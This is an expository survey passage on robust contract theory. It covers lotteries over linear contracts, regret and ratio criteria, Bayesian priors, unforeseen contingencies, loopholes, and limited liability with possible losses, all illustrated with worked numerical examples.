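A lottery can raise the principal's guarantee even when the best single contract pays the agent nothing. In the earlier example with a costly action that produces 4 and a free one that produces 1.25, paying nothing guarantees the principal 1.25, but a lottery over shares up to about 0.62 guarantees 1.53. The agent gains too, because he almost always gets a positive share instead of nothing. In Kambhampati's coin toss, by contrast, the principal gained by paying the agent less.

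If the free action produced more than 1.53, paying nothing would be the best policy and no lottery would improve on it. In general, a lottery helps unless the formula for the best guarantee reaches its maximum as the share goes to zero.

### Why nothing does better

The principal could also draw among bonuses, debt contracts or any other schedules. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that, for any lottery over finitely many contracts, she can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the same probabilities and guarantee herself at least as much. A principal who will use at most three contracts, for example, can therefore restrict herself to linear ones. Carroll's theorem is the case with one contract.

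The proof treats Nature as designing one action for each contract in the lottery. Under each contract, the agent must weakly prefer the action designed for that contract to every known action and to the actions designed for the other contracts. Finding the worst set of actions is a linear program. As in the proof for a single contract, the solution to the dual gives a straight line that lies above each contract and can replace that contract.

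Replacing the contracts with linear ones is difficult because the lines depend on one another. If the agent is indifferent under contract A between the action meant for A and the one meant for contract B, the line for B depends on the shape of A. Replacing B works if A is already linear, so the contracts must be replaced in the right order. Such an order exists unless these dependencies form a cycle.

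To rule out circles, Kambhampati and colleagues first loosen Nature's constraints a little, so that the agent may slightly prefer an action meant for another contract. Suppose two contracts are equally likely, and under each the agent prefers the action meant for the other. Nature could then swap the two actions, which would leave total surplus unchanged but give the agent more of it. The principal would get less, so the original actions could not have been the worst ones for the principal. A similar argument covers longer circles and unequal odds, and the result still holds when the loosening shrinks to zero.

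This shows that linear contracts are enough, but not that 51 is the most a lottery can guarantee. To prove that, Kambhampati and colleagues construct a technology under which no contract of any shape earns the principal more. In the running example, this technology lets the agent produce up to 51 on average for free. Above that, his marginal cost at expected output m is 1 − 51/m. He can spread output around its average however he likes.

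| Expected output | Agent's cost | Share at which he chooses it | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | Close to 0 | 51 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 51 |
| 75 | 4.3 | 0.32 | 51 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.43 | 51 |

The last row is the known action, so the principal can't rule this technology out. Nonlinear contracts do no better against it. Suppose a contract leads the agent to choose an expected output of m, somewhere between 51 and 90. He could scale back by 1%, accepting a 1% chance of producing nothing. That would cut his expected pay by at most 1% and save him about 1% of m × (1 − 51/m), which is 1% of (m − 51). Since he chooses not to scale back, his expected pay must be at least m − 51, and the principal keeps at most 51.

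The lottery and this technology form a saddle point, meaning that neither the principal nor Nature can gain by changing only their own choice. Carroll had also left open whether menus might help once the principal can randomise. They don't, because the principal gets at most 51 under this technology, whatever the agent picks from a menu.

The lottery guarantees the principal the same amount as she could be sure of if she learned the technology before choosing a contract. With that knowledge, she could always get at least 51, more than the 41.3 that follows from Carroll's argument, but under this technology she could get no more than 51.

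A lottery over contracts may not help with other kinds of ignorance. In Rosenthal's model, where the principal doesn't know what the agent believes about the odds, a single contract can already be part of a saddle point. When output could be as high as 250, a share of 3/8 guaranteed her 75. Suppose the agent believes that moving from medium to high effort replaces a one-in-three chance of producing nothing with a one-in-three chance of producing 120. High effort costs him 15 more, so she must pay at least 45 for an output of 120. She then expects to keep at most 75, and even less if he chooses medium or low effort. Against an agent with these beliefs, no lottery can earn her more than the 75 that the 3/8 share guarantees.

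### If Nature moves after the draw

The gain disappears if the technology can depend on which contract the principal draws. Nature would then choose the worst action for the principal at each share, so a lottery would guarantee only the average of what its shares guarantee separately. The principal would again do best by offering a share of 1/3 with certainty. The lottery that guarantees 51 when Nature moves first would guarantee only about 27, because many of its shares are too small to guarantee much on their own.

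Kambhampati and colleagues think a lottery should have value when the uncertainty concerns a physical process, such as which agent turns up or which production methods are feasible, because a draw just before the offer can't affect these things. They note that much recent work on robust mechanism design takes the same view, and that computer scientists routinely allow randomisation in worst-case problems.

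The disagreement goes back to 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg argued that people reasonably dislike bets with unknown odds, such as a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions. Howard Raiffa replied that someone who chooses a colour by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, whatever is in the urn. But once the coin has landed, the person again holds a bet with unknown odds. Kambhampati notes Kota Saito's argument that a decision maker may reasonably see no benefit in tossing the coin. A principal who thinks this way should use the best single contract.

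The order of events also affects whether the principal will keep to the contract she draws. Under the worst-case technology in the table, every share in the lottery earns her 51, so Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that she has no reason to change the contract after the draw. This holds only while she takes that technology as given. If she draws a share of 1/4 and then recalculates the worst case, she will find that this share guarantees her 37.5 and want to switch to 1/3.

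A firm with many similar agents could give them different shares in the right proportions instead of drawing a contract at random, as long as each agent's share is unrelated to the actions available to him. The Illinois crop leases do not show this variation, since almost all landlords in the north of the state who share the corn take half. If these landlords were guarding against the worst case, they were not hedging across tenants.

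## Worst case, regret, ratios and probabilities as standards for choosing

In the running example, a share of 1/3 has the best guarantee of any single contract. A principal who judges contracts by another standard may prefer a different share. To compare the standards, suppose every action yields either 180 or nothing. Only the payment for 180 matters, and as Dütting and colleagues note, the best contract is linear when there are two possible outputs. The known action yields 180 half the time and costs the agent 10. The agent may also have a free action that yields 180 a third of the time, for an expected output of 60. For now, the principal is sure that the agent has no other unknown actions.

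| Agent's share | Principal's profit without the free action | Principal's profit with the free action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1/9 | 80 | 53.3 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |

Any other share leads the agent to the same action as one of these three but costs the principal more. Under the max-min criterion she offers 1/3, because it gives her a worst-case profit of 60, compared with 53.3 from 1/9.

### Objections to the worst case

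The principal would make the same choice if she thought there was one chance in a thousand that the agent had the free action. She would then give up almost 20 in expected profit to avoid an unlikely loss of 6.7.

A related complaint is that real decision-makers rarely maximise an extreme worst case. Carroll replies that they rarely have a complete set of probabilities either, and that both extremes are useful models of people somewhere in between. He also suggests treating the guarantee as a mathematical property of a contract, whatever the principal's attitude to risk. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't determine what a principal should offer, because she can accept that a share of 1/3 guarantees her 40 and still prefer 1/9.

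In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler defended max-min as a rule for choosing. They gave axioms for preferences under uncertainty, one of which is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Someone who satisfies the axioms acts as though she had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. But the axioms don't determine the set, so they don't require the largest possible one, which Carroll's principal has. If every distribution in the set instead gives the free action at most a 10% chance, the share of 1/9 has a worst-case expected profit of 77.3, and the principal prefers it to the share of 1/3.

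Another objection is that good surprises don't count toward the guarantee. Suppose the agent can also succeed every time at a cost of 45. With a share of 1/3, he would earn 15 from this action and 20 from the known one, so he chooses the known one and the principal gets 60. With a share of 0.4, he would choose the new action and she would get 108. Her guarantee under that share is 39, only 1 less than the maximum, but she must still offer 1/3 under the max-min criterion.

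The criterion can also leave ties. In an earlier example, the principal knew of a second action with expected output 160 and cost 40, and shares of 1/3 and 1/2 both guaranteed her 40. If the agent has no unknown actions, she gets 60 with the smaller share and 80 with the larger, but the criterion still ranks the two equally. Tilman Börgers pointed out in 2017 that a max-min choice may even be weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. Carroll answers that a simple rule with the best guarantee can still be worth studying, even if a more elaborate one sometimes beats it.

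### Minimax regret

A principal's regret is the difference between the most she could have earned if she had known the technology and what she earns. Under minimax regret, she chooses the contract whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the most she could have earned is 80 without the free action and 60 with it. If she offers a share of 1/3 and the agent lacks the free action, her regret is 20. With a share of 1/9, her regret is at most 6.7, so she offers 1/9.

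The idea goes back to Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950, and John Milnor and Jörg Stoye have given it its own axioms. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) applies it to a principal who doesn't know which projects are available. For example, a university department might propose one candidate to the administration and hide others that the administration would prefer. The administration can approve the proposal, reject it, or approve it with some probability, but it makes no payments. The max-min criterion can't rank the administration's rules if the department may have only worthless candidates, because every rule then guarantees zero.

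Suppose each project is worth between 0 and 1 to each party, and the agent can propose only one. Consider a project worth 1 to him and 1/2 to the principal. If she would approve it, he will propose it even when he has another worth 1 to her, and her regret is 1/2. If she would reject it, it may be the only project he has, and her regret is again 1/2. Without randomising, she therefore can't guarantee a regret below 1/2. She can guarantee a regret of at most 1/2 by approving exactly those projects that are worth at least 1/2 to her.

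The principal can do better by randomising if she knows that every project is worth at least 1/2 to the agent. She approves any project worth at least 2/3 to her, and approves a weaker one with probability 1/(2u), where u is its value to the agent. Every weaker project then gives him an expected payoff of 1/2, so he has no reason to hide a better one, and her largest regret falls to 1/3. If he can propose several projects, her largest regret falls to about 0.17, because she can sometimes choose her favourite where she would otherwise have rejected everything.

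### Regret when the agent's actions are hidden

In *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) study a principal who knows the agent's actions and the odds of each output but is unsure of his costs. The possible costs of any one action differ by at most δ. They start with a contract that suits one possible set of costs and add a fraction ε of the principal's profit to the agent's pay, much like the refund that Carroll and Meng recommended.

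If profit is at most 1, this refund costs the principal at most ε. Her mistake about costs can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse for her by at most 2δ/ε, because his share of any larger loss would outweigh the mistake. If she sets ε close to √δ, both losses are small and her regret is at most a multiple of √δ. Reducing the uncertainty to a quarter halves this bound.

Bernasconi and colleagues prove that neither lotteries nor menus can improve on this rate in general. Purely linear contracts don't achieve it, because they can perform much worse than the best contract even when the principal knows every cost.

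Durandard and Ghersengorin (2024), in *Robust Regulation of Labour Contracts*, do allow for unknown actions, but the person who doesn't know them is a regulator. The firm and the worker know the whole technology, including a fixed cost that the firm pays if it hires. The regulator decides which contracts the firm may offer, and values each unit of the worker's surplus k times as much as a unit of profit. The rule with the smallest maximum regret is a minimum share of output for the worker:

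(k − 1)/(2k − 1).

The minimum is zero when k is 1 and 1/3 when k is 2, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. The firm can offer any contract that pays at least this share at every output. A higher minimum would protect workers who have jobs, but some firms would then not hire at all.

Neither model covers Carroll's principal, who chooses her own contract and thinks any unknown action is possible. With outputs of only 0 and 180, her regret is easy to calculate. She may pay too much: if the agent has a free action that always succeeds, she could have paid nothing, and her regret is 180α. She may also pay slightly too little. The agent might have one action that always succeeds but costs just too much for him to choose it, and a free one that he barely prefers to the known action. The free action produces 90 − 10/α on average, and a slightly larger share would have given her almost 180(1 − α).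 Her regret is then

(1 − α)(90 + 10/α).

Her regret under any other technology is at most the larger of these two amounts. They are equal at a share of about 0.39, where each is about 70. She offers more than 1/3 because she now cares about missing a very productive action.

The share that minimises the principal's maximum regret depends on the highest possible output. If success is worth 360 and the known action succeeds a quarter of the time, its expected output is still 90 and a share of 1/3 still has the best guarantee, but the regret-minimising share rises to 0.45. This is a serious weakness, because a principal who doesn't know what the agent can do may have little idea how much he could produce at best.

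Auster and Che (2025) find a similar sensitivity in a model of search, where a person who minimises maximum regret often becomes more likely to choose nothing as more options become available. Each extra option is another she might regret not exploring.

### Ratios to the best possible profit

The principal can also judge a contract by the fraction of the best possible profit it gives her, as Hurwicz and Shapiro did, and Chassang too, when the plain guarantee was no use. In the first table, a share of 1/9 always gives her at least 89% of the best possible profit, and a share of 1/3 gives her at least 75%, so she again offers 1/9.

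If any unknown action is possible, this standard leads the principal to give the agent a much larger share. At a share of 0.39, she keeps 61% of the best possible profit when she has paid too much, but only 36% when she has paid slightly too little. She therefore raises the share to about 0.59, where both fractions are 41%.

| Standard | Best share if only the one free action is possible | Best share if any unknown action is possible | Guarantee of the share in the previous column |
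|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guarantee | 1/3 | 1/3 | 40 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 1/9 | 0.39 | 39 |
| Highest fraction of the best possible profit | 1/9 | 0.59 | 30 |

A principal who minimises regret is less generous than a max-min principal when she fears that the agent has one mediocre free action, and more generous when she thinks the agent might have any action available.

Computer scientists have used ratios to measure how much a principal loses by restricting herself to linear contracts when she knows every action the agent can take. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues prove that with n actions, the best contract can earn her up to n times as much as the best linear one.

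| Output (certain) | Cost | Surplus | Share needed | Principal's profit with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

No share earns the principal more than 1. A bonus of 97.2 for an output of 100 would leave her 2.8, and the ratio between the two payoffs approaches 3 as the gaps between outputs widen.

The loss can't be greater than this. As the share rises from 0 to 1, the agent moves through at most n actions and ends with the one that has the largest surplus. Whenever he switches, he is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus. Her profit at that share is therefore at least as large as the increase. Since the largest surplus is the sum of at most n such amounts, some share earns her at least 1/n of it.

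The loss is also limited if the actions are similar in output or cost. For example, if the highest expected output is less than 8 times the lowest, the best contract earns at most 6 times as much as the best linear one. Large losses require many actions with very different outputs and very different costs. Limiting the number of possible outputs doesn't prevent them, since the ratio between what the best contract and the best linear one earn has no upper limit once there are three. Some nonlinear contracts can also do badly. The best contract under which pay never falls as output rises can earn only 1/(n − 1) of what the best contract overall earns.

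The same paper contains an early proof of the result, described above, that linear contracts have the best guarantee when the principal knows only costs and average outputs. Because the bound of n depends only on costs and averages, a principal with this limited knowledge can choose the best linear contract and be sure of at least 1/n of what she could have earned if she had known the distributions too.

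### Putting probabilities on unknown actions

A Bayesian principal assigns a probability p to the agent having the free action. A share of 1/9 then earns her 80 − 26.7p on average and a share of 1/3 earns her 60, so she offers 1/9 unless p is above 3/4. Guo and Shmaya describe the Bayesian approach as minimising expected regret. This is the same as maximising expected profit, since her choice of contract doesn't affect the most she could have earned.

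If there is only one possible unknown action, the principal needs only one probability. A prior over all technologies would have to assign a probability to every possible set of actions, where each action has a cost and an output distribution. Bayesian models usually avoid this by making the agent's private information much simpler. In *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025), agents differ in a single number, their type, and the principal knows how common each type is.

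If she doesn't know this, she may be able to learn it by contracting with many agents in turn. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* also considers this case, as does *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), which allows the agents' types to arrive in any fixed sequence. Regret here is the total shortfall over many rounds relative to the best single contract in hindsight. The aim is to make this total grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Such a guarantee is little use to a principal who hires once, or who worries about an action that no agent has taken yet.

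A prior can easily lead to nonlinear pay. Suppose outputs between 0 and 180 are possible, and the free action, if the agent has it, always produces exactly 60. The principal can pay a bonus of 20 for an output of 180 and nothing otherwise. The expected bonus from the known action just covers its cost, and the free action earns the agent nothing, so he is willing to take the known action. The principal then gets 80 on average whether or not he has the free one, which is better than under any linear contract for any positive p. But if he has a free action that her prior left out and that has a 1% chance of producing 180, he will take it and she will get 1.6 on average.

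### Using a best guess to choose among safe contracts

In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) combine the two approaches. Their designer has a conjectured model, but she needs approval from an authority that doesn't trust it. She shortlists the mechanisms with the highest guarantee, then picks the one that does best under her conjecture. A designer who doubts her own model could follow the same procedure.

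They apply it to a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's cost per unit. Suppose the q-th unit is worth 10 − q to the buyer, and the designer thinks the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4. The standard Bayesian solution is to buy 8 units if the cost is 2 and only 4 units if it is 4. Buying so little at a high cost gives a low-cost supplier less reason to exaggerate its cost, but it leaves the buyer with a net benefit of only 16 if the cost is 4.

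The two-step procedure adds a minimum quantity equal to the efficient purchase from the most expensive supplier, 6 units in this example. This raises the guarantee from 16 to 18 and lowers the expected benefit under the conjecture only from 18.7 to 18.3.

The procedure works well here because many mechanisms share the highest guarantee. In Carroll's model, however, the principal often has no choice left to make, because every optimal contract is linear under the full-support condition and usually only one share is best. The conjecture matters only when shares tie, as 1/3 and 1/2 do above. A principal who expects no unknown actions would then choose 1/2.

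Mishra and colleagues also consider a looser shortlist of every mechanism whose guarantee is at least a chosen fraction of the maximum. The table applies this to the running example, for a principal who allows for any unknown action but expects none.

| Required fraction of the best guarantee | Share she offers | Guarantee | Profit if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 40 | 60 |
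| 90% | 0.23 | 36 | 69.1 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 20 | 76.5 |
| 0% | 0.11 | 0 | 80 |

She gains about 9 in the case she expects if she accepts a guarantee of 36 instead of 40. This is a good trade unless she seriously doubts her conjecture, because the guarantee changes slowly near its maximum while her profit in that case rises steadily as the share falls. The last few units of profit require giving up much more of the guarantee. Lowering the share from 0.15 to 0.11 gains her 3.5 but reduces her guarantee from 20 to zero.

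## Contracts between parties who cannot foresee everything

A principal can calculate a worst case, a regret or an expected profit only over possibilities she has thought of. Since the 1990s, economists have also studied contracts between people who fail to think of some possibilities.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, use the example of a basketball fan to distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. The fan knows that Vancouver played Sacramento but not who won, so he is uncertain about the result. It has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, so he is unaware of that possibility and doesn't realize there is something he doesn't know. People can also know that there are possibilities they haven't thought of. For example, a firm may sign a one-year lease because something may come up, though it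 can't say what.

Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. Telling someone that an event might or might not happen can change their decision if they hadn't considered it, but gives them no new information if they had.

### When nobody can describe the future

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that unforeseen events do not fully explain why real contracts leave so much out. Their reason is that rational parties care only about payoffs and may be able to foresee those without foreseeing the events behind them.

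Suppose a buyer will need a product next year that is worth 100 to her, but nobody yet knows what it will be. The contract can let the seller choose a product next year and the buyer accept it for 100 or reject it and pay nothing. She will reject a useless product, so the seller supplies the right one. An initial payment can divide the gains between them however they like.

The general version also works when the values are unknown in advance. The parties agree on how the outcome will depend on the payoffs, and fill in the physical details later. Once both know the facts, the buyer lists the feasible products and what each is worth to each side. If she says that a product is worth 50 to her when it is worth 80, the seller can challenge her by offering a choice between the product and 60 in cash. She takes the product, which proves that she understated its value, because a buyer who valued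 it at 50 would take the cash.

The buyer pays a large fine for being challenged, whichever option she then takes, so she has no reason to disguise her preference. The seller receives that fine but must pay twice as much to a third party if his challenge fails, so he challenges only lies. Similar challenges deter lies about the other parts of the list. In equilibrium the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

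This may look too elaborate for anyone to use. Maskin and Tirole reply that they are studying what rational parties could achieve, and that explaining simple contracts therefore requires a theory of limited rationality. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) also points to a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find contingencies costly to deal with.

Renegotiation is a more serious difficulty. When a challenge fails, the two parties would rather share the fine than give it to a third party. The buyer might then gain by making a valid challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties could register their contract and penalise any later one. They also prove that fines of random size can solve the problem if the parties are even slightly risk-averse.

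The parties must also have correct probabilities for their future payoffs. Dekel and colleagues consider this a poor assumption for people who can't foresee events, although they doubt that dropping it would lead to interesting results. The model in *Unforeseen Contingencies* shows that the assumption is at least coherent, because its parties can calculate their expected payoffs even though no description they could put in a contract approximates the events that matter.

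Even with all these assumptions, the result doesn't cover performance pay. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker who makes a widget, which comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Effort also makes high quality more likely but doesn't ensure it. If the parties could foresee the colours, they could agree on a fixed payment for a blue widget, and a risk-averse worker would bear no risk. If they can't, no mechanism will get them to reveal the colour later, because by then neither of them cares which colour it is. His pay has to depend on quality, so he bears some risk. Output is also evidence of effort in the standard principal-agent model, so the parties must be able to describe it in advance.

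### Modelling what a person has not thought of

The usual model of knowledge starts with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. A person knows whatever is true in every state she can't rule out. Dekel and colleagues proved that no model of this kind can represent unawareness.

The fan can never know that he is unaware of the Toulouse team, since he would have to think of the team to know it. The statement "he does not know that he is unaware of the Toulouse team" is therefore true in every state. In the usual model he knows everything that is true in every state, so he knows this statement too, which means he has thought of the team.

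Later models avoid the contradiction by giving each person a list of possibilities that is less detailed than the theorist's. For example, an investment in Haiti might earn 10 if there is no revolution and lose 100 if there is one. An investor who considers only whether it will rain may assume the usual outcome and expect 10, or she may sense that either result is possible without being able to say why.

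David Kreps started from choices instead. Someone who expects surprises will pay to keep her options open. If a firm would pay to keep two suppliers available, it acts as though each might turn out to be the better one, even if it can't say when. If it would pay nothing to add a third, it acts as though the third would never be the best. Kreps showed that, under certain axioms, the value of a menu m of options is

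V(m) = Σₕ maxᵦ U(b, h), where b is an option in m.

Here h is a hidden possibility and U(b, h) is the value of option b if h occurs. The theorist infers both from the person's choices. Different lists of hidden possibilities can explain the same choices, which makes the model hard to apply. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this in 1997 by letting menus include lotteries over the options. Only one list is then consistent with the person valuing lotteries by their expected utility.

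In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. Under this rule, the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. Suppose a firm gives a strong market a 60% chance and a weak one 40%, and then realises that the government might ban its product. The rule doesn't determine the probability of a ban, but if the firm sets it at 10%, the other two probabilities fall to 54% and 36%, still in the ratio of three to two.

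### When the principal sees more

Most models of contracts under unequal awareness have a principal who has thought of everything and an agent who hasn't. The principal must decide how much to tell the agent. In Emel Filiz-Ozbay's 2012 model, for example, an insurer chooses which risks to mention to a customer.

In *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study an agent who is unaware of some of his own actions and follows a default. Telling him about those actions lets him do more useful things, but also gives him more temptations that the contract must overcome.

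The textbook salesperson illustrates the trade-off. Moderate work costs him 1 and produces 4 on average, while hard work costs him 2 and produces 6. If he knows all his options, the principal can keep at most 3.5. Now suppose he doesn't realize he could vary his effort. If he works hard by habit, she can pay him 2 and keep 4, so she doesn't tell him he could work less. If he works moderately by habit, she would keep only 3, so she does better to tell him about hard work.

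Von Thadden and Zhao find that when agents differ in awareness, contracts tend to inform them if few are unaware and leave them uninformed if many are, which reinforces the existing pattern of awareness. Their agents are risk-averse. In *Essays on contract theory with unawareness*, Ostrizek (2014) finds qualitatively different results under limited liability.

Auster, in *Asymmetric awareness and moral hazard* (2013), considers an agent who is unaware of some events rather than actions. If the principal leaves him unaware, she can exploit his incomplete picture of the job when he decides whether to accept it. But she can base his pay on an event only if she tells him about it. The best contract mentions events that are unlikely but highly informative about how hard he worked. She gains little by hiding an unlikely event, and tying pay to a strong signal of effort is a cheap way to motivate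 him.

### When the agent sees more

In robust contracting, the agent knows more than the principal. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study what such an agent chooses to reveal. In their model, the principal makes no payments and decides only which actions to permit.

Suppose a procurement manager is buying a machine for his firm, and machines come in sizes from 0 to 100. His ideal size depends on the task, which only he observes, and every size is equally likely to be ideal. The firm's ideal size is always 10 below his. If the firm knew every machine on the market, it would let him buy any size up to 80.

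Now suppose the firm can permit only machines it is aware of, and at first it knows of none near size 80. The manager does best to show it every size except those between about 72 and 88. The firm then permits every size up to 72, and also size 88. The manager will choose 88 only when his ideal size is above 80. In those cases the firm's own ideal averages 80, so 72 and 88 are equally good for it, and the model assumes that the firm settles such ties in the manager's favor.

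The agent gets the firm to permit an extreme option that it would otherwise have refused by hiding the moderate ones. If each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal size, hiding them cuts his average loss from about 27 to 9 and raises the firm's from 87 to 95. He would have gained nothing by hiding the others if the firm had known of the size-80 machine.

Auster and Pavoni find some support for this in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products and saw those products as more extreme.

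If the firm listed forbidden machines instead of permitted ones, the manager would reveal none and could buy any machine the firm had not listed. A safer way to gain flexibility is a clause that lets him ask for approval of a new machine once he has seen the task. The clause helps the firm if the machines it knows about are held fixed, but it also gives the manager a reason to reveal fewer at the start. In the example, the firm gains overall only if it already knows of a machine whose size is within about 12 of 80.

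The manager's trick relies on the firm being unaware of some sizes. A firm that could describe every size, but did not know which were available, would permit every size up to some limit and leave him no gap to exploit.

In Lei and Zhao (2021), *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, the client knows every option but hasn't thought of some states of the world. For example, an investor lets an adviser choose among numbered plans, with higher numbers for more defensive plans. The investor wants the plan's number to match the level of economic risk, which ranges from 0 to 100, while the adviser wants it to be 10 higher.

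Suppose the principal has considered only risk levels from 40 to 50. She forbids plans between 25 and 55 but permits lower ones, because she can't imagine the agent choosing them. He tells her nothing, and if the risk turns out to be 10, he chooses plan 10, although she would have wanted plan 20.

If the investor had considered risks from 40 to 70, she would forbid plans between 20 and 60. Her adviser would then do better to tell her about every risk level, after which she would forbid only plans below 20. Less aware investors therefore tend to give their advisers more freedom and learn less from them. This assumes that an investor permits plans she considers irrelevant, whereas a more cautious one would forbid them.

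### Loopholes

A long contract can still miss something important. In 2016, advisers to the clothing company J. Crew found a gap in an 87,000-word loan agreement. The company used the gap to move $250 million of trademark collateral out of its lenders' reach (Ayotte and Badawi, 2024, *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*).

Adding detail can even create a loophole. James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, opposed adding a bill of rights to the US Constitution in 1788 because a list of rights would imply that the government could infringe any right left off it. Economists tell a similar story about a colleague who wrote a very detailed contract for a new house but forgot to mention the roof. The roof leaked, and he lost in court because the judge reasoned that someone so thorough must have decided a leak was acceptable.

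*Loopholes* (Chung and Fortnow, 2016) models this reasoning. A legislator writes a law, and long afterwards a judge applies it to a single case. There are very many good actions and either one or two bad ones, with equal probability. The case is equally likely to involve a good action or a bad one. The legislator has had time to think of only one or two actions, and he knows he may have missed some.

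A lawmaker can write a law that simply bans "unfair" actions, or add a list of specific actions that are legal or illegal. Each item he adds is a tiny burden on him. The judge must follow the list. If an action isn't listed, she can rule at once or apply a fairness test, which takes effort and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Both the lawmaker and the judge want correct rulings, but only the judge cares about the effort of applying the test.

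Suppose the test is wrong 5% of the time, and the effort of testing is as bad for the judge as a 20% chance of error. Testing is then as bad for her as a 25% chance of error. Under a bare law, the case is equally likely to be good or bad, so ruling without the test would be wrong half the time. She therefore applies the test.

Suppose the legislator has thought of one bad action. If he lists it, the chance that an unlisted case is bad is at most one in five, so the judge rules such a case legal without a test. But there is a 1/2 chance that a second bad action exists, and if it does, a 1/4 chance that it comes to court. Listing the first action would therefore lead to a wrong ruling 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% under the bare law, so the legislator leaves it out.

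A legislator who has thought of two bad actions lists both, because there can't be a third. The judge's inference is therefore reasonable, since longer lists tend to come from legislators who have missed less. With other numbers, legislators list every bad action they know. In some cases they also list a good action that will almost certainly never come to court, to show how much they have thought of.

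Chung and Fortnow prove that adding a sentence saying the list is incomplete changes nothing. A legislator who had thought of more would gain just as much from adding the sentence, so the judge learns nothing from it. One such sentence is the Ninth Amendment, which says that listing some rights does not deny others.

The result holds only if judges consider what the legislator had probably thought of. Chung and Fortnow point to an 1892 case about a statute that banned hiring workers from abroad. The statute exempted actors, singers and several other occupations, but not pastors. The Supreme Court still let a New York church hire an English pastor. The result also requires the legislator to ignore the judge's effort. A legislator who cared about that effort as much as the judge does would list every bad action he knew.

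### What Carroll's principal can foresee

Carroll's principal is, in everyday terms, aware of her own unawareness, because she suspects that the agent can do things she hasn't thought of. Mathematically, though, she is only uncertain. She can describe every possible action by its cost and its probability of producing each output, but she doesn't know which actions are available. She can therefore let the agent choose any action and rely on his pay to guide the choice, whereas Auster and Pavoni's principal has to name each action she permits.

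Like Maskin and Tirole's parties, the principal describes events only by their effect on payoffs, but she needs no probabilities for what the agent might be able to do. Her caution may be a reasonable way to model someone who expects surprises. Dekel and colleagues mention a version of Kreps's formula that takes the worst hidden possibility instead of adding up all of them. They suspect there may be no formal way to distinguish someone who fears unforeseen events from someone who is cautious about events she can list.

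The principal still has to list every possible output and its value before she writes the contract. If she offers a share of 1/3 and then hears that the agent might cancel orders, she has no reason to change the share, because her guarantee of 40 already allows for any effect on output. But the guarantee doesn't protect her if he might bribe a customer and expose her to a fine that her measure of output leaves out.

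## Losses, private benefits and harms the contract does not measure

A fine for bribery can invalidate the guarantee of 40 because Carroll's model assumes that output includes everything the principal cares about. It also assumes that output is never negative and that the agent gets nothing from an action except his pay. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time shows how much the guarantee depends on each. In the running example, the known action still has an expected output of 90, costs the agent 10 and does no damage, but unknown actions may cause damage.

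### Losses the principal can measure

A salesperson can lose a firm money by selling goods below cost. Suppose output can fall as low as −L, and the principal still can't take money from the agent.

If the principal pays the agent a third of any positive output and nothing for a loss, he can gamble at her expense. Suppose L is 70, and a free gamble yields 180 slightly more than a third of the time and loses 70 otherwise. His expected pay from the gamble is slightly more than the 20 he would net from the known action, so he takes it, and she loses almost 7 on average.

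The agent needs something to lose. Carroll notes that the best contract in this case pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds its lowest possible level:

w(y) = α(y + L).

The agent now gets αL for producing nothing, and less than that if he makes a loss. As before, he will give up at most 10/α of output to save the cost of 10, so expected output is at least 90 − 10/α. In that worst case, his expected pay equals what the known action is worth to him, α(90 + L) − 10. Subtracting this from output gives the principal's guarantee:

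100 − α(90 + L) − 10/α.

As in the original problem, this is largest when the last two terms are equal. The best share is therefore √(10/(90 + L)), and the guarantee is

100 − 2√(10(90 + L)).

When L is 70, the best share is 1/4 and the guarantee is 20. The guarantee reaches zero when L is 160.

L is the worst possible result, not the average loss, so a principal who can't put a limit on losses has no positive guarantee. The highest possible output doesn't appear in the formula. Similarly, in Carroll and Meng's model of random shocks to output, the guarantee shrinks to zero as the lowest possible shock falls, and it disappears if shocks have no limit in either direction.

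An agent with money of his own can cover part of a loss. Suppose L is 160 and he can pay up to 40. The principal can then reduce his pay by 40 at every output, which leaves him breaking even on the known action and raises her guarantee from zero to 40. If he can pay more than 40, she has to raise his share of output to keep the job worth taking. If he can pay up to 115, he gets half of output and her guarantee is 70, and if he can pay up to 240, he can buy the whole project for 80.

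### Benefits the agent gets from an action

An unknown action may also be worth something to the agent apart from his pay. A purchasing manager might favour a supplier who offers him a job. Suppose such private benefits can be worth up to b.

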